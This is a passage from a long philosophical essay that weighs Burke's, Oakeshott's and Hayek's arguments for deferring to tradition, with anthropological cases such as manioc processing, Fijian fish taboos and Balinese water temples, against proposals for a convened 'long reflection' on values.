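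But Burke advised people to distrust their own reason and rely on what they had inherited, and generations that took his advice would not have judged independently. Suppose only five of the 101 generations made up their own minds, and the rest copied the majority of those five. The tradition would then be right about 59 per cent of the time. If everyone copied the first generation, the figure would be 55 per cent however long the tradition lasted. So the more people defer to their ancestors, the less reason later generations have to defer to them. Burke said he could no longer tell which of his opinions he had learned from others and which he had thought out himself. The same is probably true of most people's morals, so the age of a tradition is a bad guide to how many independent judgments went into it. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of many minds*, examine the same problem in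 courts that follow the decisions of earlier or foreign courts.

Vermeule's other objection is that Burke compared tradition with private reason, when the alternative is usually another group of minds. A judge who sets precedent aside can often defer to a legislature, and so seldom has to rely on private reason. A citizens' assembly also pools many minds. If its 101 members each judged independently and were right 55 per cent of the time, their majority would be as reliable as that of 101 independent generations with the same accuracy, and much more reliable than that of only five.

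A Burkean can reply that people alive at the same time share schools, fashions and sources of news, so they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people in different centuries make different ones. This is a good reason to consult the past. But each generation also learns its morals from the one before, and powerful people in different centuries have often had the same interests. Free Athenians gained from slavery, as later slaveholders did, so they tended to make similar errors about it.

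Changed conditions can do more damage than copying. Suppose past generations were good at judging whether a norm suited farming villages, but we now need to know whether it suits a city. If their judgments are irrelevant to that question, each is no better than a coin toss, and neither is the majority. If the features that made the norm look good in a village are the ones that make it harmful in a city, each old judgment might be right only 45 per cent of the time. The majority would then become less reliable as more ancestors were added. A majority of 101 would be right about 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than once in a thousand. Vermeule makes a related point about law, which may keep moving towards the best rule but never get close because conditions change faster than the law does.

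Deference to tradition needs support from outside the theorem, though none of this shows that tradition is usually wrong. Sunstein (2006), in *Burkean Minimalism*, thinks judges have the best case for following tradition when, among other conditions, established traditions are generally just, suited to society's needs or at least acceptable, and judges are poor at building theories. But people who disagree about deferring to tradition usually also disagree about whether it is just.

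### Testing a norm by living under it

Burke's best reply is that generations test institutions as well as judge them. He wrote that people try old institutions by their effects, and that institutions pick up corrections over time that nobody planned. In the village with the rule against selling land to outsiders, families may obey without thinking, but they still find out in a bad harvest whether they have kept their land. On this view, each generation adds a trial of the norm even if it adds no judgment. Copying does not reduce the number of trials, so the calculation about copying judges no longer applies.

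The value of these trials depends on how much more likely good norms are than bad ones to survive them. Suppose a good norm has a 95 per cent chance of lasting through each generation and a bad one has an 85 per cent chance. After ten generations, about 60 per cent of good norms would remain and about 20 per cent of bad ones. Someone who began by thinking a norm equally likely to be good or bad should then be about 75 per cent confident that it is good. Survival is therefore real evidence for a norm, even if nobody has ever understood it. But a norm that mainly hurts people who have no power to change it may survive as easily as a good one. In that case its survival is no evidence that it is good, however long it has lasted.

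The reply is also hard to reconcile with Burke's claim that effects appear late. If a reform can look successful for decades before it goes wrong, an inherited norm can do slow damage for just as long, and the generation living under it may not notice. Burke admitted that it was hard to say how much of Europe's prosperity came from its old manners and opinions, but said we must presume that they had done good on the whole. General prosperity is weak evidence for any one custom, just as the port's neighbours could not tell what had made it rich.

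### Who has to prove what

In *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value* (2016), the philosopher Kieron O'Hara reduces Burkean conservatism to two principles. His knowledge principle is that societies are complex and keep changing along with the people in them, so "both data and theories about society are highly uncertain". This uncertainty alone is no reason for caution, because an unforeseen effect might be good, so O'Hara adds a change principle. People typically undervalue the present state of society, and nobody can fully know in advance what an innovation will do. Change always risks destroying something beneficial and may not achieve its purpose. Societies should therefore be wary of it, and the burden of proof should fall on the innovator. Any change should ideally be incremental, reversible where possible and rigorously evaluated before the next step.

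This argument depends heavily on the claim that people undervalue what they have. In *Burkean Conservatism, Legibility and Populism*, O'Hara defends that claim by looking at how reformers argue. They pick out one failing, such as inequality, and pass over whatever else a society does well. They also compare existing institutions, whose accidents and bad luck are on record, with a proposal that has no record. This is a fair criticism of people with grand plans, but it is less convincing about everyone else because, as O'Hara acknowledges, people also tend to feel losses more keenly than gains and to overvalue what they already own. He treats long survival as a good but fallible sign that something is useful, and gives the Mafia as an exception.

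The principles are harder to apply when conditions change regardless of what anyone decides. Suppose a factory opens near the village and most young people go to work there. The rule against selling land has a long record, but only in a village of farmers. Keeping the rule is now also an experiment, and under the knowledge principle its future effects are as uncertain as those of a new rule. O'Hara accepts that doing nothing carries risks. He also says that there is less to lose from change where things are already bad, and contrasts Syria in 2016 with Luxembourg. But even in Syria, he would leave the burden of proof on the innovator. That seems wrong for the village once everyone agrees that circumstances have changed, because both sides are then proposing something untried and both should have to give reasons.

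O'Hara's advice about how to change things holds up better. The villagers could let families lease land to outsiders for five years, see what happens, and then decide whether to allow sales. This works as long as conditions change slowly enough for people to learn from one step before they have to take the next.

O'Hara says that his principles are a guide to how a conservative should argue, not how to act. He thinks they were consistent both with Margaret Thatcher's first government, which set out to weaken the British trade unions, and with its opponents in her own party, who wanted to keep the post-war settlement. The two sides disagreed about what was worth preserving and how bad things had become. The principles leave a similar choice open here. A worldwide pause on irreversible decisions would be an enormous innovation, and its supporters would have to justify it. But sending out probes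 that nobody can recall would also be an innovation, and it would fail the test of reversibility completely. The change principle is a better argument against sending such probes than against a narrow ban on them.

### Burke and the distant future

Longtermists give great moral weight to the effects of present actions on the very distant future. In *Burkean Longtermism*, Leopold Aschenbrenner shares their concern but wants to base it on a sense of inheritance. He writes about his great-grandmother, who was born in Germany in 1934 and saw the firebombing of Dresden, and asks what people alive now will pass on to their great-grandchildren. He recommends a strong initial trust in inherited habits, mores and institutions. He distrusts schemes for steering the long-run future and would rely instead on experiment, competition and the correction of errors.

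In practice, he favours economic growth, human rights, and protection against pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and tyranny. He worries about falling birth rates and about cultures becoming more alike. He wants religious groups to remain free to live in what he calls parallel societies, with truly different ways of life. The jury calculation supports him on this last point, because if the world's cultures merge into one, a thousand peoples may supply little more evidence about how to live than one would.

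Aschenbrenner's argument for distrusting grand schemes is weaker as an argument for trusting tradition. He imagines a longtermist in the Middle Ages who concludes that the best thing to do for the future is to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. The example is a good warning against imposing the results of one's reflection on everyone else. But plenty of respectable people in medieval Europe already approved of holy war, so this longtermist would have been following inherited opinion. Aschenbrenner also points out that time has overturned many of our ancestors' most fervent beliefs, which is a reason for humility about old mores as well as new plans. MacAskill uses the same fact to argue for thinking longer before acting.

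Growth is a difficult case for him too. He lists it among the forces that have proved good over long periods, yet he says stagnation has arguably been the historical norm. Sustained growth is therefore fairly new, and has had much less time to prove itself than most of the customs he wants to protect. It also moves people out of villages, changes how they earn a living and brings them into contact with strangers, so those customs have to work in conditions where nobody has tested them.

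## Oakeshott: moral practice that cannot be written down

Burke believed a thoughtful person who examined an old prejudice would usually find the wisdom in it. Oakeshott, who taught at Cambridge and from 1951 at the London School of Economics, doubted that anyone could state all of that wisdom. He thought people show much of what they know about living together only in how they behave, so any written version leaves part of it out.

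Oakeshott set out the underlying distinction, between technical and practical knowledge, in "Rationalism in Politics" (1947). People can formulate technical knowledge precisely, as rules, recipes or facts. A student can learn it by heart from a book and apply it mechanically. Practical knowledge exists only in use. *Romanticism in Politics*, Falck's early review of Oakeshott's essays, quotes Oakeshott as saying that nobody can teach it in the ordinary sense. An apprentice picks it up by spending time with someone who is constantly practising it. Oakeshott thought every activity, including scientific research, involved both kinds.

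His favourite example was cookery. A recipe may say to fry the onions until soft and season to taste. An experienced cook knows how soft, what to do if the onions are old, and when the dish has enough salt. Someone could memorise the whole book and still cook badly, because its author summarised what cooks already knew for readers who knew some of it too. Oakeshott's rationalist counts only technical knowledge as knowledge. An essay from FEE, an American free-market foundation, describes a rationalist cook who responds to each ruined dinner by looking for a better recipe book.

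Moral and political principles are like recipes in this respect. Oakeshott called them "abridgments" of customs and skills, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), which adds that experience and judgment can also be wrong. A practice can also be sound when the stated reason for it is false. Cooks used to say that searing meat seals in the juices. It doesn't, but seared meat tastes better. A commission that judged searing by the cooks' stated reason might have abolished a good practice.

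### How much people can put into words

Knowledge might be hard to put into words, it might be impossible to put into words, or it might change when people try. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these claims, which have very different consequences for a body that meets to discuss values.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that at about the same time as Oakeshott, and probably independently. McIntyre, in *The Critique of Scientism*, sets out Ryle's argument that some ability has to come before any rules. Ryle's opponents held that people act intelligently only when they first consult a rule in their heads. But people can choose well or badly which rule to consult, so to choose intelligently they would need a second rule, then a third to choose the second, and nobody could ever begin. Even someone who had the right rule would face the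 same problem in applying it.

This shows that stating a rule is different from having a skill, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is impossible to state. Even if a chess player wrote down every principle she uses, her pupil would still have to learn to recognize when each one applies.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the term tacit knowledge and held that "we know a great deal that we cannot tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. An observer can state this rule, but hardly any cyclists know it, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also noticed that a pianist who starts attending to her fingers may get confused and have to stop, so attention can disturb a skill,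 at least for a while. Fennell, comparing the two men, recounts that Oakeshott reviewed Polanyi's main book and approved of much of it, but complained that reading it was like hacking through a jungle.

Oakeshott himself makes the strongest claim, that people can state part of what they know how to do but never the whole. In a later essay that McIntyre quotes, he says that judgment is "not merely unspecified in propositions but is unspecifiable in propositions". In his writing on morals, he adds that people damage a practice when they try to live by the stated version of it.

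If moral knowledge were only hard to state, a long reflection would have centuries to state it. If it is impossible to state in full, the participants' conclusions will always be incomplete, but they could still be useful, as some cookery books are even though all of them are incomplete. Knowledge that is impossible to state may still be possible to copy, since machine-learning systems now acquire skills from examples without anyone writing the rules. Only the claim about damage gives a reason to expect that reflection would leave people worse off.

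### Habits and ideals

Oakeshott's "The Tower of Babel" (1948) contrasts two forms of moral life. In the first, morality is a habit of affection and behaviour. People act as they have learned to by living among others, without first consulting a principle. Children learn this morality as they learn their native language, by imitating others and then adapting what they imitate, and the learning has no identifiable starting point. In the second form, people consciously pursue ideals or observe rules. They first have to decide in words what is good, then defend it against critics, then work out what it requires of them. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*, notes Oakeshott's worry that in this second form, having the right ideals can come to matter more than acting on them.

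Oakeshott thought habit was the flexible form of moral practice, though most people would expect it to be the rigid one. In a passage reproduced in *Traditions Encourage Openness* (2019), he says that no traditional way of behaving has ever stayed fixed. He wrote that custom is only "blind as a bat", presumably because a bat finds its way very well. Custom changes in small ways that nobody intends as reforms.

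Languages change like this. English speakers once said "thou" to one person and "you" to several. They began to use "you" to a single person as a mark of respect, and over several centuries they extended the courtesy to more and more people, until almost nobody said "thou". Nobody planned the change, and people could understand each other at every stage. Morals can change in a similar way. Suppose children in a village always stand when their father comes in. One father lets his children stay seated when they are tired, and the neighbours see that no harm comes of it. A generation later children stand only for guests, and nobody has had to argue against respecting fathers.

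People who have reasoned their way to an ideal find it harder to make such adjustments. Once they have put the ideal into words and defended it, a small departure looks like a mistake or a betrayal. They are also likely to pursue one ideal at the expense of others, forgetting charity in their eagerness for justice. Meanwhile, circumstances keep changing. In Oakeshott's account, revolutions usually come when people finally overthrow a long-standing aversion to change, so the morality that changes least from year to year is most likely to break.

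The comparison with language is helpful, but it makes custom look better at correcting itself than it is. When a speaker is misunderstood, both speaker and listener lose by it and usually find out at once. But a father whose children are afraid of him may lose nothing by it and never find out. Custom may therefore adjust quickly to suit people whom others have to please, and slowly or never to suit everyone else.

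Stated ideals can also be more flexible than Oakeshott suggests. Since 1868 the American constitution has promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. For decades judges held that segregated schools were compatible with this promise, and in 1954 they held that such schools violated it, though the wording had not changed. Oakeshott could reply that American life changed first and the judges' reading followed. But if people can reinterpret an ideal as their practice changes, a society with written ideals need not be more brittle than one without them.

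His historical evidence is also thin. Laursen reports that Oakeshott's two main cases are the Roman world of the first four centuries, with moralists such as Epictetus, and Christianity after formulated ideals had replaced the habits of the earliest believers. But Oakeshott himself says that the old Roman habits had already lost their vitality, so people may have turned to ideals because their habits were failing.

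Another part of the essay applies more directly to the long reflection. *The Religious Sensibility of Michael Oakeshott* (2012) explains that a morality of ideals requires people to judge their conduct at every moment by a vision of perfection. Oakeshott thought this was a reasonable risk for individuals but not for societies. A person who tries to live perfectly and fails can hope that a forgiving society will take him back, but a society that tries it has nothing to fall back on and gets "a chaos of conflicting ideals". Ord pictures humanity as a single agent that reflects and then acts on its conclusions, and that agent would have no wider society to fall back on either. The danger, however, would come mainly from acting on the conclusions, not from the reflection itself. Oakeshott's point is therefore a better argument for letting many communities try different answers than for refusing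 to look for any.

### The pursuit of intimations

Oakeshott needed to explain how people who distrust ideals can reform anything. In "Political Education", his 1951 inaugural lecture at the London School of Economics, he said that reformers pursue intimations. An intimation is a hint, in the way people already live, of a change that would make their arrangements more coherent.

*Oakeshott's Pilgrimage Past J. S. Mill* (Fuller, 2015) describes Oakeshott's example of votes for women. By the time British women got the vote, law and custom increasingly treated them as citizens in other respects, so excluding them from elections had become absurd, and Parliament ended the exclusion. Oakeshott didn't think anyone needed a theory of natural rights to see this, and he avoided calling the change progress. The method resembles Hayek's immanent criticism, except that Hayek had a test for whether rules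 fit together, while Oakeshott left it to judgment.

Incoherence in the law does not by itself determine how people will respond to it. In principle, Parliament could have made the law more coherent by taking away women's other rights. Swiss men voted against national women's suffrage in 1959 and for it in 1971, though the incoherence was there both times. British campaigners had spent decades demanding equal rights as a matter of justice. Oakeshott thought appeals to abstract justice had only rhetorical value, but the rhetoric probably did a lot to make people notice the incoherence.

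A further difficulty is that Oakeshott, as Fuller stresses, meant the phrase to describe what politicians "actually succeed in doing", whatever they believe they are doing. Even revolutionaries fall back on the customs and ideas they claim to have left behind. If so, the members of a convened body would be pursuing intimations too, and nobody could criticise them for failing to. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin saw this problem. She points out in *The Roots of Conservatism Oakeshot and the Denial of Politics* that even if nobody can act purely on reason, people can still believe in rationalism and act on that belief, and a critic of rationalism has to show what harm they do.

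### The argument against convened reflection

Oakeshott never wrote about a long reflection, but his essays supply an argument against one:

1. Living well with other people depends mostly on practical knowledge.
2. Nobody can put all of this knowledge into words.
3. A convened body works in words. Its members exchange reasons and issue principles.
4. So its conclusions will be an abridgment of the practices its members already know.
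5. People who let an abridgment govern a practice behave worse and adapt less easily.

So a society should not take its morals from a convened body, however wise the members are.

The first premise is convincing for much of ordinary life. Someone who knows how to tell a friend an unwelcome truth could not write complete instructions for doing it. But Ord and MacAskill also want people to consider how much weight to give those who will live a million years from now, or whether to settle other galaxies, and nobody has a practised skill in these matters. Oakeshott could reply that people learned words such as "fair" and "harm" in dealings with family and neighbours, and should not expect clear answers when they apply them to such unfamiliar questions. That is a good reason to be modest about the answers, but not a reason to leave the questions to custom, because no custom exists for them.

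Ryle's regress supports the second premise, but it does not show how much gets left out. A trained cook can make an unfamiliar dish from a recipe because she supplies what the author omitted. People who share a practice can likewise tell one another a great deal.

The third premise is the weakest, because the members of a body bring their skills to it. A panel of cooks can taste two soups and agree on the better one without being able to explain why. A citizens' assembly on assisted dying could include nurses who have sat with hundreds of dying patients, and their verdict on a particular case would draw on knowledge they could not state. The assembly would lose much of this knowledge if it had to justify a general rule and discard whatever it could not justify. A body that judges cases, or tries out an arrangement and watches what happens, would lose less of it.

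If a reflection lasted for centuries, the nurses would die and be succeeded by people who had grown up under it. People would still acquire practical knowledge, but if the reflection took up most of their lives, they would become skilled mainly at debating how to live. This is a serious objection to the pure version, in which the world stops to think, but a much weaker one to MacAskill's later picture, in which many cultures carry on living in different ways.

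The fourth premise holds to the extent that the second and third do, so the claim that abridgments do harm rests on the fifth. The cases from Rome and the early Church do not establish that claim, and everyday practice also offers counterexamples. Pilots fly by practised skill, yet they work through a written checklist before take-off, and few passengers would want them to stop. Oakeshott could accept the checklist because it remains subject to the pilot's judgment, but his complaint would then apply only when people put the written version above the skill.

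### Reflection inside practices

Many old practices consist largely of reflection. Judges explain why one case differs from another. Catholic priests hearing confession have to weigh what a penitent knew and intended, and for centuries casuists reasoned from clear cases of right and wrong to doubtful ones. The philosopher Peter Winch made this objection more generally. According to *Winch on Following a Rule*, he accused Oakeshott of treating both rules and reflectiveness as inessential to most human behaviour. Winch thought that someone who follows a custom must be able to get it wrong, and so must have some grasp of what would count as a mistake.

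Oakeshott answered a similar criticism from another philosopher, D. D. Raphael, by saying that he had never thought of custom as free of reflection. "The Tower of Babel" supports him, since he says there that the pure pursuit of ideals is "not, by itself, a possible form of morality at all", and that actual moralities mix both forms. He thought habit should create a morality and reflection should criticise it, and he complained that people in the modern West expect the roles to be reversed. He valued reflective criticism because it allows a society to examine its habits and explain them to others.

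This is a good reply, but it narrows what Oakeshott can object to. If he accepts reflection as a way to criticize customs, then like Hayek he has no objection to a court, a confessor or a citizens' assembly that reviews one custom at a time, or even to a worldwide discussion that does the same for centuries. He can still object to a body that produces ideals and expects everyone to live up to them. Some early descriptions of the long reflection come close to this, since in them humanity first finds out what is of value and then tries to achieve it.

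### Contradictory intimations

Fennell discusses the Oakeshott scholar Mark Mitchell's objection that one tradition can contain conflicting intimations with equal authority. In the village where no family may sell land to outsiders, custom may also hold that people can do as they like with what they own. When the young leave to work in the factory, the villagers can follow custom either by keeping the rule or by dropping it.

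Laursen cites Neil McInnes, who observed that the welfare state, which Oakeshott seemed to oppose, had grown piecemeal out of Elizabethan poor relief and religious charity. This was the sort of unplanned growth Oakeshott admired. Laursen also cites Neal Wood, who asked how a tradition that is always changing could serve as a standard.

Oakeshott answers that he never promised a standard. In *The Definition of a University*, a lecture given in Calgary, Oakeshott (1967) called the human inheritance "miscellaneous and incoherent" and said that people can find suggestions in it but no clear message, so they have to use their judgment. People who reason from principles are in no better position, because liberty conflicts with order and justice with charity.

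Oakeshott is right about principles. But if custom does not settle which custom the villagers should follow, they have to talk it over, and they may do this better if they meet, hear from the families who want to sell, and keep a record of what they decide. This is convened reflection on a small scale, and he gives them no reason to avoid it.

### People whom a practice harms

Pitkin's most serious charge is that an appeal to tradition mainly helps people whom the tradition already favours. She also asks what Oakeshott could say to a new nation that colonial officials had put together without regard to tribal boundaries. Its people would have several traditions with conflicting implications and no shared one to consult. Finally, she complains that when a tradition breaks down, Oakeshott always blames people for abandoning it and never allows that they followed it faithfully and it failed.

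British campaigners for women's votes could point out that the law already treated women as citizens in other ways. An enslaved person in Aristotle's Athens had much less inconsistency to expose, because Athenian custom treated slaves as property in most respects. Such a person needed a principle that holds whether or not existing practice supports it, for example that nobody may own a human being.

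Oakeshott would say that this principle also came out of practice. Greeks knew what freedom was because some of them lived as free citizens, and a critic of slavery asks them to extend to others something they already understand. In the Calgary lecture he adds that the inheritance contains much that people have neglected or forgotten, and that a good teacher draws their attention back to it. So a critic may find support in a half-forgotten poem or religious teaching when current custom offers none.

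This explains where principles come from, but people harmed by a practice still need to state them. Oakeshott granted that an appeal to abstract justice can have persuasive value, and the slave wants to persuade. He also thought of political ideologies as cribs for people without political experience. Slaves and colonial subjects lacked that experience because others had shut them out of politics, so even on his view they had good reason to use a crib. The objection succeeds against anyone who would leave reform entirely to those who are at home in a practice. It supports giving outsiders somewhere to state their case, which is far less ambitious than searching for humanity's final values.

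### If all the information could be collected

Suppose researchers could gather all the scattered facts that Hayek thought no planner could collect. They interview every person alive, record everything each person can state, and give the convened body a way to search the records.

Oakeshott's objection would still stand, because it applies even to one cook alone in her kitchen, whose knowledge is all in one place and who still cannot write down everything she knows. Hayek also believed that people follow rules they cannot state, but he trusted such rules largely because groups that followed them had prospered. Oakeshott made no such argument, and he thought Hayek had turned resistance to planning into a doctrine of its own. In the Calgary lecture he said that people have no reason to believe "that what is better survives more readily than what is worse". He thought that no part of the inheritance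 survives unless people care for it.

Oakeshott therefore does not have to show, as Hayek does, that selection favoured good norms, but he also gives up Hayek's reason for expecting undesigned change to turn out well. He relies on inherited practice because, he thinks, people have nothing else to judge with. He told his audience in Calgary that the inheritance contains everything of value and is the ground of every judgment of better or worse, and that there is no "mirror of perfection" to hold up in its place. Even if that is true, it applies to good and bad customs alike, so the villagers will not learn from it whether their rule about land still protects anyone in a bad harvest.

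## Evidence that traditions hold knowledge their followers cannot state

Hayek admitted that his history of moral rules was conjectural, and Oakeshott argued mostly from examples like cookery. Anthropologists have since tested whether customs contain knowledge that their followers cannot explain. The best-known advocate of this idea is Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist and the author of *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). He argues that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to cultural evolution, in which learned behaviour varies, people copy it, and some variants spread further than others. He thinks this process builds up, over many generations, practices that nobody could have worked out alone.

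Many of these practices work although their users do not know why, which researchers call causal opacity. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, gives the example of cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize meal. When interviewers asked about the ash, people said it was their "custom" and not necessary. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from maize, and so prevents the disease pellagra. European settlers adopted maize without the alkali. According to *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post on Henrich's book, about three million Americans fell ill with deficiencies from eating maize before scientists identified the vitamins involved in 1937.

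Some of Henrich's other examples do not show that anyone had knowledge they could not state. In 1854 Isaac Strain led 27 men into the Panamanian rainforest, where the local Cuna people lived comfortably. Six of the men died of starvation or poisoning. Henrich concludes that clever, experienced men cannot survive without the right culture. But Strain had ignored the Cuna's advice, so the Cuna could evidently have told him some of what he needed to know.

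### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a root crop that tolerates drought and poor soil and protects itself with cyanide. Its cells store the cyanide in a compound called linamarin, which is kept apart from an enzyme that can break it down. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing the root ruptures the cells and mixes the linamarin with the enzyme. The linamarin then breaks down in stages and releases hydrogen cyanide, which later processing steps can drive off.

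The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Measurements on a Brazilian flour made by a simpler process show roughly what such steps do. Grinding reduced the total cyanide only from 160 to 149 milligrams per kilogram, pressing reduced it to 68, and roasting to 5. Someone who tested the roots straight after grinding would think grinding had achieved almost nothing, though it prepares the roots for the later steps.

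Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day processing manioc. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Henrich imagines a mother who tries to save time. She boils the roots, finds that they no longer taste bitter and nobody gets a stomach ache, and reasonably concludes that the other steps are unnecessary. Years or decades later, her family develops goitre or nerve damage. Because the old method worked, she has probably never seen either condition, so she has no reason to blame the manioc.

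Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for processing it. Henrich reports that it became a staple, that some African groups developed effective processing, and that chronic poisoning remains a serious problem. The worst form of this poisoning is konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis, mainly of the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 published cases up to 2009, and the true number is probably far higher. Even health workers found the cause hard to trace, and during a 1981 outbreak in Mozambique they first suspected a virus. Milder harm is even harder to notice. *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes lower mental performance in children who live in konzo areas but show no sign of the disease.

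However, ignorance of the right technique only partly explains the African cases. Nzwalo and Cliff attribute poor processing in konzo areas to short cuts that people take in established methods when they are short of food because of drought, crop failure or the chance to sell their cassava. In the Kahemba district of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the recommended method is to soak the roots for three or four nights. According to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, people there often cut processing short when trade is intense or harvests fail, and konzo reportedly affects up to a fifth of the population in some villages. Some other African methods remove nearly all the poison, including about 99.5 per cent of it in the making of miondo, a fermented food from Cameroon. Diet matters too, because the body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide, and konzo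 affects people who eat little except cassava.

Growers also understand a good deal about the plant. Acute poisoning is easy to notice because symptoms usually begin four to six hours after a meal, according to *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour*, an investigation of a Ugandan outbreak. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* reports that Congolese villagers grew bitter manioc because thieves took the sweet kind. Farmers on the Peruvian Amazon use sophisticated breeding strategies to manage the plant's toxicity, according to The Conversation's *Cassava*.

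People who process manioc generally know that it is poisonous, but they probably could not have learned from their own experience which steps prevent the slow damage. This gap in their knowledge is smaller than Henrich's account suggests, but a commission would need the missing information before recommending a quicker method.

### Fish taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic sea organisms and build up in large predators. The toxins cause diarrhoea and tingling that can last for months, and can harm a foetus or pass to a baby in breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

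The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods, five of which they had classed as toxic based on the scientific literature: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. More than 87 per cent of the mothers said these five were taboo during pregnancy. Fewer than 5 per cent avoided staples such as yams or fruit.

The researchers then calculated how often 75 women, with 269 pregnancies between them, remembered being ill from fish at different times of their lives:

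| Period | Chance of fish poisoning per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult life outside pregnancy and breastfeeding | 7.0% | – |
| Whole pregnancy | 4.3% | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% | 61% |

The last 28 weeks give the fairer figure for pregnancy, because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first three months.

Nearly every woman kept the main taboos, so the researchers could not compare women who kept them with women who did not. Henrich and Henrich accept that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding may have lowered the poisoning rates. Many women drop the taboos on shark and turtle when they start breastfeeding, yet they are poisoned even less often than during pregnancy. Shark and turtle are the less toxic of the tabooed foods, so this does not refute the explanation that the taboos reduce poisoning, but it suggests that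 they are probably not the only cause of the lower rates.

According to Alexander's review, the women did not really know why they avoided shark, and when anthropologists pressed them, they said that the baby would be born with shark skin. They may not have meant this literally, any more than parents do when they tell children that a funny face will stick. The villagers have a name for fish poisoning and describe its symptoms much as doctors do, so some women may have understood the danger better than their answer suggests.

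Fewer than 5 per cent of the women mentioned learning any taboo from direct experience. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter from "wise women" whom the village respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. If young women copy those with the best reputations, and those women tend to have useful habits, a helpful taboo can spread without anyone testing it. But the same copying would spread useless taboos just as well if reputation depended on something other than useful habits.

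Some useless taboos had spread, though not to most people. Between about 13 and 37 per cent of pregnant women avoided foods in a middle group that included octopus, freshwater eel and pork. The researchers think some women avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless, because they look like morays. The study is valuable partly because its list of 17 foods could reveal useless taboos. Every taboo that nearly everyone kept concerned a toxic animal, while most of those that only a minority kept were mistakes.

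### Water temples in Bali

Balinese rice farmers share water that flows down through terraces. SFI Press's introduction to a 1993 paper by the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer describes the trade-off they face in choosing when to plant. If they all plant at once, there may not be enough water, especially for those furthest downstream. If each plants at a different time, pests always have a growing field to move to. A fallow period over a large enough area can keep pest losses at around 1 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent when farmers crop continually.

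The farmers manage this through a network of temples to agricultural deities and the goddess of the lake. Rethink explains that temple ceremonies settle the planting calendar, and that farmers flood their paddies after the harvest to kill pests. So neighbours can plant, harvest and flood together, while groups elsewhere on the river follow a different timetable and so need water at other times.

By the 1980s, modern farming methods, pesticides and hybrid grains had disrupted this system, and yields were falling, according to the Santa Fe Institute. Lansing told development officials that the temple rituals managed water and pests successfully. They went ahead with their plans anyway, according to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*. In 1987 he and Kremer began to compare different schedules in a computer model that used historical rainfall. The temple system performed much better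 in the model than government policy did, and officials eventually acknowledged that their interference had done serious harm.

Lansing and Kremer also used the model to study how the network could have arisen. In the model, each group of farmers compared its harvest with its neighbours' and copied the most successful schedule. The groups soon settled into clusters much like the real temple networks, although no group could see the whole river. This makes an undesigned origin plausible but does not establish it, since later work found that the result depended on assumptions about pests and how farmers make decisions. The falling yields also cannot be attributed to scheduling alone, because the grain and the pesticides changed at about the same time.

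The knowledge in this case was mostly dispersed rather than tacit. Lansing says farmers had learned to control pests by flooding, which suggests they could explain that practice. Probably nobody could have explained how the timetables of a whole river fitted together. Farmers also meet at the temples to agree on a calendar. The case is therefore good evidence against letting a planner override local arrangements, but it hardly counts against deliberation, since the arrangements that worked included a good deal of it.

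### Wheels and bows

Nobody recorded how the Fijian taboos or the manioc methods began, but *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a technique improved in the laboratory. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. According to the French research agency CNRS, the wheel goes faster when the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates more when its centre of mass starts higher up.

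The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and could see the previous person's final settings and speeds. They also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs tested their understanding of the distance from the axle, and the other five tested their understanding of the centre of mass. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later participants understood them no better than the first.

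In a second version, participants also wrote down a theory for the next person. Most theories mentioned only one of the two factors, and Derex and colleagues found that people who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities. Passing on theories had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved, but the narrower exploration gives some support to Oakeshott's suspicion that written versions of a practice make people less adaptable.

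Olivier Morin, who took no part in the experiment, admired it but pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that learners "do not tinker at random". The students avoided adjustments that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so they must have understood something. They also saw the result of each attempt within seconds. A family that changes how it prepares manioc may wait twenty years for a result, and people who change a moral norm may never agree on what the result was. The experiment therefore shows how much people can improve something without full understanding when conditions are very favourable.

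Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) studied people's causal knowledge of a real technology, the bows made by Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Boyd, who had also worked on the wheel experiment, concluded in Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* that a complex technology can evolve with "only partial causal understanding". Harris stressed that the makers did have causal knowledge of certain key features.

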